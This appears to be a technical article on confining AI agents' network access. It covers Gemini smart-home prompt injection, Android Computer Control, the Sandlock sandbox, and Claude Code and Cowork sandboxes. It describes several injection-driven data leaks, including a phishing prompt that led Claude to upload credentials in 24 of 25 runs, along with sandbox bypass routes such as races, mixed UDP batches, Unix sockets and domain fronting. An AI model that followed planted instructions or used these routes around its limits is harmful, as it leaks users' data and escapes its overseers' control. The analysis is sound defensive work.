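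Some devices instead receive their final command from a smart speaker or hub over the home network. The phone's permission doesn't apply to either one.

A stricter destination list on the phone would not help much. Questions about the weather and commands to open a window both go from the Gemini app to Google, so a rule that blocked Google's address would disable the whole assistant. The owner could block the controller's outgoing connection at the router, but would then also lose remote control of the window. Disconnecting Google Home from Gemini is more practical. Nassi and colleagues similarly advise users to enable as few of the assistant's agents as they can.

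### Other programs that act for an agent

The study's attacks on phone apps used another program's access more directly. To leak the victim's calendar, the assistant opened the browser at a web address that contained the titles of six meetings, and the attacker's server recorded the address. The browser made that connection under its own UID, so an Android rule that let the Gemini app contact only Google's servers would not have covered the browser. Similarly, the attack that streamed video of the victim used Zoom, which already had camera access.

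Remote tool servers create the same problem for agents on other computers. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes such servers that let agents work directly with the systems behind an app.

For example, a company might run an agent on a laptop, a tool server at 10.20.0.8 and a customer database at 10.20.0.5. The laptop's grants allow the agent to reach the tool server but not the database:

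f(agent, TCP, 10.20.0.8, 443) = allow

f(agent, TCP, 10.20.0.5, 5432) = deny

The tool server has its own grant to contact the database. When the agent calls a tool, the server queries the database and returns the answer. Both machines have enforced their policies correctly, but the agent has obtained customer data from a machine it is not allowed to contact.

Whether this is worse than a direct connection depends on the server's tools. A server that can only look up one order by its number exposes much less than the database. If the server accepts any database query, denying direct access achieves very little. A network policy cannot distinguish between these two servers, because the agent connects to the same address and port in either case.

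When an assistant uses a cloud connector, which links it to an online service such as file storage, the assistant provider's server contacts that service. The user's machine exchanges only its usual traffic with the provider. Lampson's transitivity rule would require the company to confine the provider's server as well, which the company normally cannot do.

### How Android governs assistants that operate apps

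An assistant can also use another app by operating its screen. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework in which the app runs on a virtual display in the background while the assistant takes screenshots, decides what to do and sends taps, swipes and text. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

To use the framework, an assistant must be preloaded by the phone's manufacturer and hold a privileged Android permission. It requests a session for at most six apps, and Android itself displays the dialog that asks the user to agree. Only one session can be active at a time.

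Google also controls which apps are eligible for Gemini task automation. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found that phones download the list from Google's servers. On 12 November 2026 the list for the stable version of Android 17 had 114 apps, up from 106 two days earlier. Each entry includes the certificate that signs the genuine app, so a counterfeit with the same name does not qualify. Siddiqui tested the feature with Zomato, a food delivery app on the list. Gemini found the restaurant, put a dish in the cart and left the payment to the user.

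The phone's owner has some further controls:

- Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists three settings for screen automation, which are "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". 9to5Google found that "Ask every time" was the default in a test version of Android 16.
- In May 2026, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promised separate switches for individual apps and a record of the apps that assistants had used in the past 24 hours.
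- On phones with a separate work profile, an assistant in the personal profile cannot operate work apps. According to Android Enterprise, administrators can also turn the feature off entirely on phones they manage.

Computer Control is a default-deny policy that grants access to named apps instead of network addresses. It is better than a network grant in some respects, because a certificate identifies an app more reliably than an address identifies a service, and a session limited to a few apps is narrower than permanent access to a whole home network.

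Permission to operate an app covers actions as different as reordering a coffee and changing the delivery address. Google's help page says that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends messages or changes details, which is a weaker guarantee than a rule that the operating system enforces. The page also warns that text inside an app could hijack the assistant. It calls monitoring by the user the most important protection, but that is hard for someone who handed over the task in order to do something else.

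Computer Control also does not apply the assistant's network restrictions to the target app. If a smart-home app with local network access were on the list, Gemini could use it to control devices in the house without having that access itself. Slack, a workplace messaging app, is already on the list, so Gemini could send private information out through it. However, a listed app may not work yet, and Siddiqui reports that Microsoft Word and Outlook do not.

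Refusing screen automation does not stop Gemini from acting through connected cloud services. If Gemini can do a task through a connected service, it uses that service instead of the screen, and connected services have separate settings.

### Whose wish the request expresses

A sceptic could reply that confused deputies are much older than AI. Hardy's example was a compiler that overwrote a billing file. On this view, the program that acts should check the request, so the fault lies with services that accept an assistant's requests too readily, and network permissions were never meant to correct that.

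This argument has considerable merit, because the window maker's server can identify the device as a window and the command as "open", while the phone's kernel can identify neither. The server could refuse to open a ground-floor window at night, or require a PIN, as some smart locks do. Google is also developing an interface that would give phone apps similar information. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how an app can offer named functions, such as creating a task, which an authorised assistant calls with stated arguments. An app can check such a call more easily than it can interpret a series of simulated taps.

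These checks work well for commands that are nearly always wrong, but less well for ordinary ones such as opening a window, which is what the owner bought the motor to do. The maker's server receives the same command from the same account whether the owner asked for it or a stranger's invitation caused the assistant to send it, so the server can't distinguish the two cases.

Google's server is better placed to tell where a command came from, since it has both the owner's words and the invitation. But the model reads both in one conversation, and Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that current models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Even if the model labeled the owner's commands, a hijacked model could add the same label to an attacker's command.

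Nassi and colleagues suggest two checks that don't rely on the model's judgment. The first asks the user to confirm whenever the assistant has read outside material and then tries to start another agent. This is simple, but it would interrupt many harmless tasks. The second runs the request twice, with and without the outside material, and asks the user only if the results differ. In the window attack, the window opens only when the invitation is present, which shows that the invitation caused it to open.

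The comparison also raises false alarms. If the owner says, "Turn on the boiler an hour before my first meeting," the right action depends on the calendar, so removing the calendar changes the result. Systems such as CaMeL and Tether try to be more precise by tracking the data behind each tool call.

Whichever check triggers the question, the user must answer it where a hijacked assistant cannot interfere. Yair's second attack succeeded because Google's defence accepted a reply in the conversation as consent. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* adds that the danger was greatest when people used only their voice, such as while driving. An operating-system dialog that named the window would be harder to fake, but a driver could not safely read it. A spoken PIN is convenient, but the assistant hears it and might use it for a different command.

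Tracing planted text does little against a misaligned agent. Suppose the owner asks for a cooler bedroom before leaving for the weekend, and the agent opens the window and leaves it open. Nobody has planted an instruction, so rerunning the request without outside material would produce the same result. The maker's server would have to detect that the owner wanted a cooler room but did not want the house left open for two days.

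## Sandlock: checking the connect and send calls of agent commands

A coding agent on a Linux computer does much of its work by running commands there. When it installs a package or downloads a page, the command's own process opens the connection, so the kernel can check that process. Android could not make this kind of check when Gemini opened a window, because the request went through Google's servers.

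Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is an open-source tool that applies default-deny network rules to each command an agent runs. It is probably the closest existing match to per-process default deny for agents. Wang and Zheng designed it for a developer's workstation, where commands run beside source code and login keys and the developer may lack administrator rights. They assume a command may be hostile or may process hostile data. They trust the kernel, the agent's runtime and Sandlock's own supervisor, a process that monitors the command. They exclude attacks on kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine instead when mutually hostile users share a machine.

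Sandlock starts a command as follows:

1. It creates a child process, which will later become the command.
2. The child gives up the ability to gain new privileges, then applies the network and file rules to itself.
3. The child waits until the supervisor, in the parent process, is ready.
4. The child closes every file and connection it inherited except its standard input, output and error streams.
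5. The child starts the command.

Step 4 removes an exception that Bernstein deliberately made for sockets that are already connected. With no grants, the command cannot open any TCP connection or even create a UDP socket. Any program it starts inherits the same rules.

Li and colleagues found that coding agents checked network access in individual tools, so a shell command could avoid the check. Sandlock checks the shell command too, but not the agent's runtime or any web tools that run inside the runtime. Wang and Zheng write that a runtime can also give up its own network access after it starts, but according to Sandlock's documentation for version 0.8.3, that feature applies only to files. To check the runtime's connections too, a developer has to start the whole agent inside Sandlock and grant it access to the address of the model's server. The agent's commands inherit that access unless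 the developer confines them further.

### Rules the kernel enforces alone

Sandlock uses Landlock wherever it can. Landlock is a Linux security module that lets any program restrict itself without administrator rights. A program can add restrictions later but never remove them. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), the official documentation, Landlock's network rules specify ports, not addresses, so a program that may connect to TCP port 443 may do so on any machine.

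If a command's grants specify only TCP ports, Sandlock passes them to Landlock and the supervisor is not involved. Wang and Zheng call this the direct path. It adds no overhead to each call, but it hardly protects an internal network, because internal websites use the same ports as public ones.

When Wang and Zheng published their paper in May 2026, Landlock had no rules for UDP. Linux 7.2, which came out in August, added rules for UDP ports, and Salaün describes them in the documentation for that version. Buffet (2026), in *[PATCH v5 2/6] landlock*, wrote the part that controls outgoing messages. It checks the port when a program sets a socket's destination with `connect`, and again whenever a program sends a message with an explicit destination. A program that needs to look up names over both TCP and UDP now requires three permissions: to connect to TCP port 53, to send to UDP port 53,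 and to use a local UDP port that the kernel chooses for the replies.

Version 0.8.3 of Sandlock still sends all UDP traffic through its supervisor. Landlock's new rules would let Sandlock move some of that work into the kernel, but only for grants that allow a UDP port on every machine, because Landlock still cannot restrict UDP traffic by destination machine.

### Copying the address before checking it

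Sandlock uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, when a grant names a host, an address or a range of addresses, when the traffic is not TCP, and when the developer has written rules for web requests. Seccomp can pause a call and notify another process, in this case Sandlock's supervisor, which decides what happens next. Wang and Zheng call this the on-behalf path because the supervisor makes the call for the command.

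In an example with invented addresses, a command might try to reach a package registry at 203.0.113.30, an attacker's server at 198.51.100.66, a company wiki at 10.20.0.9 or a company database at 10.20.0.5.

| Grant | Checked by | Registry, port 443 | Attacker, port 443 | Wiki, port 443 | Database, port 5432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | kernel | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| port 443 anywhere | kernel | allow | allow | allow | deny |
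| registry, port 443 | supervisor | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| 10.20.0.0/16, port 443 | supervisor | deny | deny | allow | deny |

Most developers would want the third row for installing packages. It blocks the leak to the attacker and the visit to the wiki. Unlike Android's permission, the check doesn't depend on the network interface, so it also covers a company network behind a VPN. Services on the same computer, at 127.0.0.1, need a grant too.

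The supervisor has to avoid a race. A program passes an address to `connect` by giving the location in memory where the address is stored, and a program can have several threads, which run at the same time and share that memory. A careless supervisor could be fooled like this:

1. Thread A stores the registry's address in memory and calls `connect`. The kernel pauses thread A and notifies the supervisor.
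2. The supervisor reads the address and finds it on the allowlist.
3. Thread B, which is still running, overwrites the address with 198.51.100.66.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel reads the memory again and connects to the attacker.

The source file Sandlock's *network.rs* shows how the supervisor prevents this:

1. It copies the address from the command's memory into its own.
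2. It duplicates the command's socket and asks the kernel which protocol the socket uses.
3. It checks the copied address and port against the allowlist for that protocol.
4. It calls `connect` on the duplicate socket, using the copied address.
5. It returns the result to the command.

The original and the duplicate refer to the same socket, so the command has a working connection, as if it had made the call itself. Thread B can still overwrite the address, but nothing reads it again. If the check fails, the command immediately gets the error "connection refused", which an agent could mistake for a sign that the server is down.

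The supervisor makes an exception for calls that contain no address or a non-internet address, and lets the kernel carry them out directly. The kernel then reads the command's memory again, so the copy gives no protection. Some calls that send several messages at once still need checking, contrary to comments in the source code that these exceptions leave nothing to check. This part of the design most needs an outside review, because the whole defence depends on the supervisor classifying each call correctly while other threads may be changing it.

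Moving the check into the kernel doesn't remove every race either. Buffet found that one thread can convert a socket from IPv6 to IPv4 while another is sending on it, which changes how the kernel interprets an address whose type the program left unspecified. His patch blocks sends to such addresses from IPv6 sockets.

### Streams, messages and local sockets

A TCP socket has one destination for the life of the connection. Later sends carry no address, so they need no further check once the supervisor has approved that destination. A UDP socket can send each message to a different machine, so each message that has its own address needs its own check. The supervisor makes that check for calls that send a single message.

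Another Linux call, `sendmmsg`, can send many messages at once. According to its source code, Sandlock checks this call less strictly. If every message in the batch has an internet address, the supervisor checks and sends them in order, stopping at the first one that breaks the rules. If any message has no address or another kind of address, the supervisor hands the whole batch to the kernel without checking any destination. A command with a grant for some UDP traffic could apparently use such a mixed batch to send a message to a forbidden machine.

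Unix-domain sockets are outside the network allowlist, as they were in Bernstein's proposal, so a confined program could use one to have a less confined program act on its behalf. Landlock can block connections to "abstract" Unix sockets created outside the sandbox since version 6 of its interface, which Sandlock requires. It gained control over Unix sockets with a file system path only in version 9, and Sandlock's documentation mentions only the abstract kind.

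This could matter on a developer's machine, where container software such as Docker usually takes instructions through a Unix socket with a path. If a command could contact that socket, and the developer's account had permission to use it, the command could start a program outside the sandbox with full network access. Wang and Zheng do not report testing this, so a careful developer would check it before relying on the network rules.

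### Names and addresses

`connect` takes an address, not a name such as `github.com`, so Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, before the command starts, and adds the resulting addresses to the allowlist. It also gives the command a private version of `/etc/hosts` that contains the same addresses. Linux programs look for known names in this file.

Fixing the addresses at the start defeats an attack called DNS rebinding. The owner of a domain name can change its address at any time. If Sandlock looked up the name again for each connection, the owner of an allowed name could point it at 10.20.0.5 and direct the command to the company's database.

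A second benefit is that a command whose grants name particular hosts needs no access to a DNS server, because it does not have to look up any names. Android had to leave name lookups open to every app with internet access, and an app could use them to leak data. Sandlock can close that channel, as long as the command cannot send its lookups through another program on the machine.

Sandlock's allowlist is somewhat inconvenient. If a service changes its address during a long run, the command loses access until someone restarts it. Developers also can't write `*.example.com` to allow all of a company's servers, because Sandlock cannot look up a name with a wildcard in it. They must list each name or allow a range of addresses, which version 0.8.3 accepts. That version also lets developers replace the allowlist with a list of forbidden destinations, for example to block 10.0.0.0/8 and leave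 everything else open. Any internal machine outside the listed ranges then remains reachable, as with Android's permission.

A more serious problem is that large hosting companies serve many customers' websites from the same address. Once Sandlock has turned an allowed name into an address, a command can connect to that address and request a different website, which an attacker may own. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and say that allowing addresses and ports is "necessary but not sufficient".

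### Rules for web requests

Sandlock also has a second set of rules, which apply to the contents of web requests. Each rule can specify a method, a host and a path. The method is the type of request, such as GET, which usually fetches a page, or POST, which usually submits data. A developer could allow GET requests for any page on `docs.python.org`, allow POST requests to a single path on a model provider's server, and forbid any path that contains `/admin/`.

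The supervisor enforces these rules by connecting the command to a proxy on the same computer. The proxy reads the start of each request and forwards the request if the rules allow it.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy normally couldn't read it. To read a request, the proxy has to pose as the website to the command, and as the command to the website. A program that checks certificates will refuse the connection, because the proxy cannot present one from an authority that the program trusts. Sandlock therefore creates a temporary certificate authority and adds it to the list of trusted authorities that the command reads. Some programs, including Node, have a built-in list, and the developer has to point them to the new certificate separately.

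Without that certificate, the proxy does not inspect traffic on port 443. A developer whose encrypted requests fail may add the host's port 443 to the allowlist, which makes them work again. The rules on methods and paths then no longer apply to encrypted requests, and the developer cannot tell this from the command's behaviour.

Even with inspection, the rules don't cover the account a request uses. Suppose a command is allowed to upload files to one path at a storage service, and planted instructions give it the attacker's access key for the same service. The upload has the allowed method, host and path, but the file goes to the attacker's account.

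The proxy also adds code that has to be correct. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust. That is small enough to read in full, as Anderson specified in his third requirement, though parsing web requests is harder to get right than comparing an address with a list. The Linux kernel underneath is far too large for anyone to verify completely.

### Changing a grant during a run

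An agent asked to update and test a project may issue a single shell command that does both. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests often doesn't. A fixed permission for the whole command must allow the access that installation needs, so the tests get it too, even though they execute third-party code that was just downloaded.

Sandlock lets the runtime's developer supply a function that it calls whenever the command makes one of several system calls, such as those that start a program, open a file or connect to a server. The function can allow or refuse the call and tighten the rules for the rest of the run. In this case, the function would remove all network access once the test program starts.

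The function can see the name and arguments of each new program. As before, there is a race, because another thread could change them after the check. Here Sandlock can't start the program on the command's behalf, so it freezes every process and thread that might share the memory that holds them. If it can't, it refuses to start the program.

A program's name is still weak evidence of what it does. Refusing to start `curl` achieves little, because hostile code can rename `curl` or make the same request itself. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and treat the name as a signal that the work has entered a new phase, relying on the network and file rules for confinement.

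Tightening does not appear to affect TCP connections that are already open. The supervisor decides whether to allow a connection when the command opens it, and the source code has no step that closes existing connections. An installation script that connects to an allowed server and keeps running in the background could therefore go on sending after the function has removed network access. Android's filter would cut off such a connection because it examines every packet. With Sandlock, the damage should be limited, since the connection can only lead to a server that the original grants allowed.

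More simply, the runtime can run the installation and the tests as two commands with separate grants. Either way, somebody has to decide what access each step needs. If the runtime let the model choose, a hijacked model could request whatever access the attacker needed. Sandlock makes it easy to give each command a narrow grant, but it cannot work out what that grant should be.

### What the tests measured

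Wang and Zheng ran their tests on an ordinary workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They first checked ten cases where they knew what Sandlock should do.

| What the cases covered | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files, with and without a grant | 4 | as intended |
| Connecting to a host on the allowlist and to one that is not | 2 | as intended |
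| Reading a private folder from a stage with a grant and from one without | 2 | as intended |
| Exceeding limits on processes and memory | 2 | as intended |

Only two of the ten cases concern the network. They show that the basic check works, but none of the ten includes an attempt to win the race against the supervisor, send UDP messages to a forbidden address, get past the web rules or use a connection after the function has withdrawn the grant. No language model took part, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The evidence that Sandlock would contain a hijacked agent therefore comes mainly from its design. Yair got around Gemini's defences in less than two months, which suggests some caution here.

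The performance results are more thorough. Sandlock's documentation reports that starting and running `echo`, a trivial command, took 2 milliseconds without a sandbox, 7 with Sandlock and 307 with Docker. For an agent that runs thirty commands in a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds and Docker about 9 seconds. The shorter delay is an advantage because people tend to switch off security tools that make them wait.

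To test sustained work, Wang and Zheng used Redis, an in-memory database. They sent it 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients and took the median of five runs.

| | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The differences are within the normal variation between runs. The documentation reports a slightly larger slowdown, with Redis at 97.1% of its normal speed. But this test is weak evidence of how much checking destinations slows a program. Redis was the server, so it mostly answered connections that others had opened, and it ran under fixed rules that the kernel enforces alone.

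A separate test measured the on-behalf path by having two confined programs send a 256-byte message back and forth, with the supervisor handling every send. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least 114 microseconds, up from 33. That would be a heavy burden for a busy database, but it hardly matters for an agent, because a request to a model's server takes at least 100 milliseconds and the added 35 microseconds is at most 0.035% of that. The paper gives no timings for the web proxy.

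Wang and Zheng also ran Python, Node, `make` and the testing tool `pytest` unmodified, after granting access to the folders these programs use for temporary files. They leave a wider survey of developers' tools to future work.

### Splitting a task into stages

A destination check works best when a command has no reason to contact any host. Wang and Zheng therefore propose splitting a task into stages, each with its own sandbox. The stages pass data through pipes, which are one-way kernel channels from one program's output to the next one's input.

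They are responding to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An instruction planted in the content can then make the agent leak the data. Dividing the agent's work into stages can separate these three capabilities.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to count last week's complaints about late deliveries and post the total to a reporting service. The complaints are in a private file, which is also untrusted because customers wrote them.

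| Stage | Private files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Count the complaints | complaints file | none |
| Post the total | none | reporting service, port 443 |

If the first stage follows a complaint's instructions to send the file to an attacker, its `connect` call fails. The second stage can send data only to the reporting service, and it cannot open the file.

The first stage can still write the whole file into the pipe, and the second will post it to the reporting service. Sandlock controls what each stage can reach but does not examine what passes between them. The shop's developer could add a small program that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 1,023. A hijacked first stage could then leak at most ten bits per run, the same as Lampson's bill. It could also report the wrong total, which no size limit would prevent.

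The first stage may need a language model to understand the complaints, but most agents use a model on a remote server, which a stage without network access cannot reach. The developer could run a smaller model inside the stage. The documentation suggests another arrangement, in which a planner writes a program and a second stage runs it on the data without network access. The planner writes the program before anything has read the complaints, so their text cannot influence the program. This works well for counting and sorting, but less well for judging whether a complaint is justified.

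Some tasks cannot be split into stages. To answer a customer's email about a missing parcel, an agent has to read the message, look up the private order and send a reply whose wording depends on both. Wang and Zheng accept that a legitimate step often needs all three abilities, and that confining a single process cannot then separate them. They also leave it to the developer to choose sensible stages, and Sandlock strictly enforces the chosen division even if it is a bad one.

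Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *AgentKernel*. An instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule, so they argue for checking the data's meaning as well, with system-call checks as a backstop.

Wang and Zheng suggest allowing such checks by having the proxy hold outgoing web requests until the runtime approves the stage that produced them. Sandlock can already hold back a command's changes to files until the runtime accepts or discards them, but it cannot take back a message once it has left the machine. Holding requests would work for posting a total at the end of a task, but not when a command needs the server's answer before it can continue, as it does when installing a package.

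## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: uploads to blocked and allowed destinations

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock without a language model, so their results show little about how a real agent behaves when it meets a network rule. Anthropic has more experience of this because its agents run on customers' computers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, covers Claude Code, its coding agent, and Claude Cowork, which does office work in a folder the user chooses. It includes two cases in which Claude sent private data to the wrong place. A network rule could have blocked the destination in the first case, but in the second the product needed access to the destination to work.

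### From asking to refusing

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Within weeks, users developed the approval fatigue that Pirch and colleagues expect. The more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful developer might approve just as many requests. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't report it. Anthropic reports that experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, and that they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting is a reasonable way to catch a mistake that develops slowly,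 such as a bad redesign of a program, but a single command can leak data, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

Anthropic then added a sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but they have no network access by default. Claude Code therefore no longer needs to ask before each harmless command, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%. This figure measures the burden on users, and Anthropic does not report how many harmful connections the sandbox refused.

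Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, part of the current Claude Code documentation, explains how the sandbox restricts network access. On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, a private view of the network. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile restricts each command. On both systems, a command can reach outside machines only through a proxy that checks the requested domain name against an allowlist.

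Sandlock resolves names to addresses in advance, whereas this proxy relies on the name the command supplies. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so a command can name an allowed site on the outside of an encrypted connection and request a different site inside it. This technique, called domain fronting, usually works only if the same company hosts both sites.

A process outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether to apply the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click could lead this process to run a command outside the sandbox. Anderson's second requirement in 1972 was that the system always invoke the monitor. Claude Code meets this requirement only if nobody grants a bad exception.

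Timing caused a similar gap. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, if a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, a settings file in the project could start a command as soon as Claude Code opened, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads such settings.

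Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not instead of one. That seems right, since a 17% miss rate is high when a single upload can cause harm.

### Defaults in other sandboxes

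Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers agent sandboxes with a similar default. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a new sandbox blocks outgoing TCP traffic unless a rule allows the destination, and blocks all outgoing UDP traffic. Name lookups go through a resolver that applies the same policy, which reduces the leak that Android allows. The sandbox contains no credentials unless the user supplies them.

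How much this blocks depends on the allowlist that comes with the product. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets:

| Preset | What an agent can reach at the start |
|---|---|
| Open | everything |
| Balanced | AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services |
| Locked Down | nothing, not even the server that runs the agent's model |

Balanced and Locked Down are both default deny, but they would constrain an attacker very differently. Docker's *Security model* warns that the default list includes broad wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI.

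By contrast, a sandbox from the hosting company Vercel has unrestricted access to the public internet until the developer selects a policy that denies everything or allows only listed destinations. An older page of Docker's documentation also describes a default policy of "allow", so Docker appears to have become stricter.

### Credentials sent in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a phishing exercise against the company's staff. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

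With so few runs, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be from about 80% to nearly 100%. The exercise used only one prompt, so it doesn't give a rate for phishing in general. Even so, the result is far worse than Claude's record against planted text. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

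The likely reason is that the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's defences in and around the model check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the harmful step. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. The comparison that Nassi and colleagues proposed for the Gemini assistant, which runs a request with and without outside material, would not help either, because the harmful step is part of the request and would appear in both runs.

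Anthropic concludes that only two kinds of limit hold in this situation: network rules, which can block the upload whatever the reason for it, and file rules, which can keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. This conclusion is based on the design, not on measurements. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the 25 runs with the limits on.

The argument is convincing for the upload that Claude attempted, because a proxy blocks connections to unlisted servers regardless of who requests them, but less so if the attacker picks a different destination.

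| Limits in force | Upload to the attacker's own server | Upload to the attacker's account at an allowed service |
|---|---|---|
| None | leak | leak |
| Network rules only | no leak | leak |
| File rules only | no leak | no leak |
| Both | no leak | no leak |

Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, belongs in the second row because its commands may read files outside the project. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep folders of cloud credentials out of an agent's container, which would move those credentials to the last row. File rules work well for credentials that the task doesn't need, but they can't protect the project's own source code this way, because a coding agent has to read it.

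Repeating the exercise with the limits on would test the employee as well as the software. If the sandbox blocked the upload, the employee could still approve running the command outside it, and had already agreed to run the whole prompt for a supposed colleague.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff discussed it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack and might follow the instructions. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. Stricter network rules on the employee's computer would not have restricted those agents, because they had their own access.

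### An upload that the allowlist passed

Many of Cowork's users can't read a shell command, so asking them to approve one would achieve little. Anthropic instead runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel. The VM can access the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the real computer. The user's stored credentials stay outside the VM, and a proxy checks outgoing traffic against a list of allowed domains.

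In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the VM, and no process outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the loop that calls the model out of the VM and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the VM still restricts any code the agent runs.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. This change matters more for network access because the VM's rules don't apply to a tool server outside it, so an agent can use one to get around them, as with remote tool servers. Docker's sandboxes have the same arrangement, and Docker tells users in its documentation to treat local tool servers as trusted. In both products, how well the agent's code is confined depends on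 the choice of tools.

Someone outside Anthropic reported a failure in Cowork that did not involve a tool server. A malicious file in the shared folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its services. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account through `api.anthropic.com`, which the proxy had to allow because Cowork uses that domain to reach the model.

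Keeping the user's credentials out of the VM did not help, because the attacker had supplied a key. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" but also that its custom proxy was the part that failed. Both descriptions are fair, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too coarse.

### Two uploads with the same fields

Suppose a user asks Cowork to upload a meeting agenda to her own Anthropic account. Later, a planted instruction makes Cowork upload a salary list to an attacker's account.

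| | Agenda | Salary list |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Cowork's VM | Cowork's VM |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP |
| Address | api.anthropic.com | api.anthropic.com |
| Port | 443 | 443 |
| Account | the user's | the attacker's |

The policy function f takes only the first four rows as inputs, and a function gives one answer for one set of inputs. So

f(Cowork's VM, TCP, api.anthropic.com, 443)

is either "allow" for both uploads or "deny" for both. The administrator can write the rule in any way at all, and this will still be true. It makes no difference whether the address is a number or, as here, a domain name.

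The same reasoning gives an exact condition for when a policy can work. Let G be the set of requests that the user intends and B the set of harmful ones. For any request r, let π(r) be the values of the fields that the policy can see, and let π(G) and π(B) be the collections of those values for all the requests in G and B. A policy can allow all of G and refuse all of B exactly when

π(G) ∩ π(B) = ∅

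which means that no intended request has the same visible fields as a harmful one. If the two collections overlap, at least one intended request and one harmful request look the same to the policy, and it must treat them alike. If they don't overlap, the policy can allow every combination in π(G) and deny the rest.

Adding the account as a fifth field removes the overlap between the agenda and the attacker's upload, but other overlaps can remain. For example, a planted instruction might tell Cowork to upload the salary list to the user's own company account, where twenty colleagues could open it.

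| Upload | Account | Rule over four fields | Rule with the account added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, at the user's request | the user's | allow | allow |
| Salary list, planted instruction | the attacker's | allow | deny |
| Salary list, planted instruction | the user's | allow | allow |

The first and third uploads still have identical fields. Adding the file name would distinguish them, but not if the agent copied the salaries into the agenda. If the policy also checked the file's contents, it would have to determine whether a list of salaries belongs in an agenda, which it might if the meeting is about pay. That depends on what the user wanted, which the request doesn't contain.

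Checking more fields is also harder. The account is inside the encrypted part of the request, so checking it requires a decrypting proxy like Sandlock's.

The same overlap makes a leak hard to find afterwards. In a log of programs, destinations and ports, the entries for the two uploads would differ only in their times. Anthropic similarly says that when planted text misleads an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. For companies that use Cowork, the VM also hides the agent's activity from the security software on the computer. Administrators can export event logs later, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

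Destination rules still stop an attacker who has no account at any allowed service. But they give little protection if an allowed service is open to the public, because an attacker can sign up.

### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding the account to the check, in effect. Each VM receives a token for its own session, with fewer powers than the user's full credentials, and Anthropic can revoke that token separately. A new proxy inside the VM then handles requests to Anthropic's API as follows:

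1. It intercepts the request and reads the credential in it.
2. If the credential is the VM's own session token, the request may go on to Anthropic's servers.
3. If the request carries any other key, such as one from a planted file, the proxy rejects it.
4. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address, since an allowed service that forwards traffic would open a second way out.

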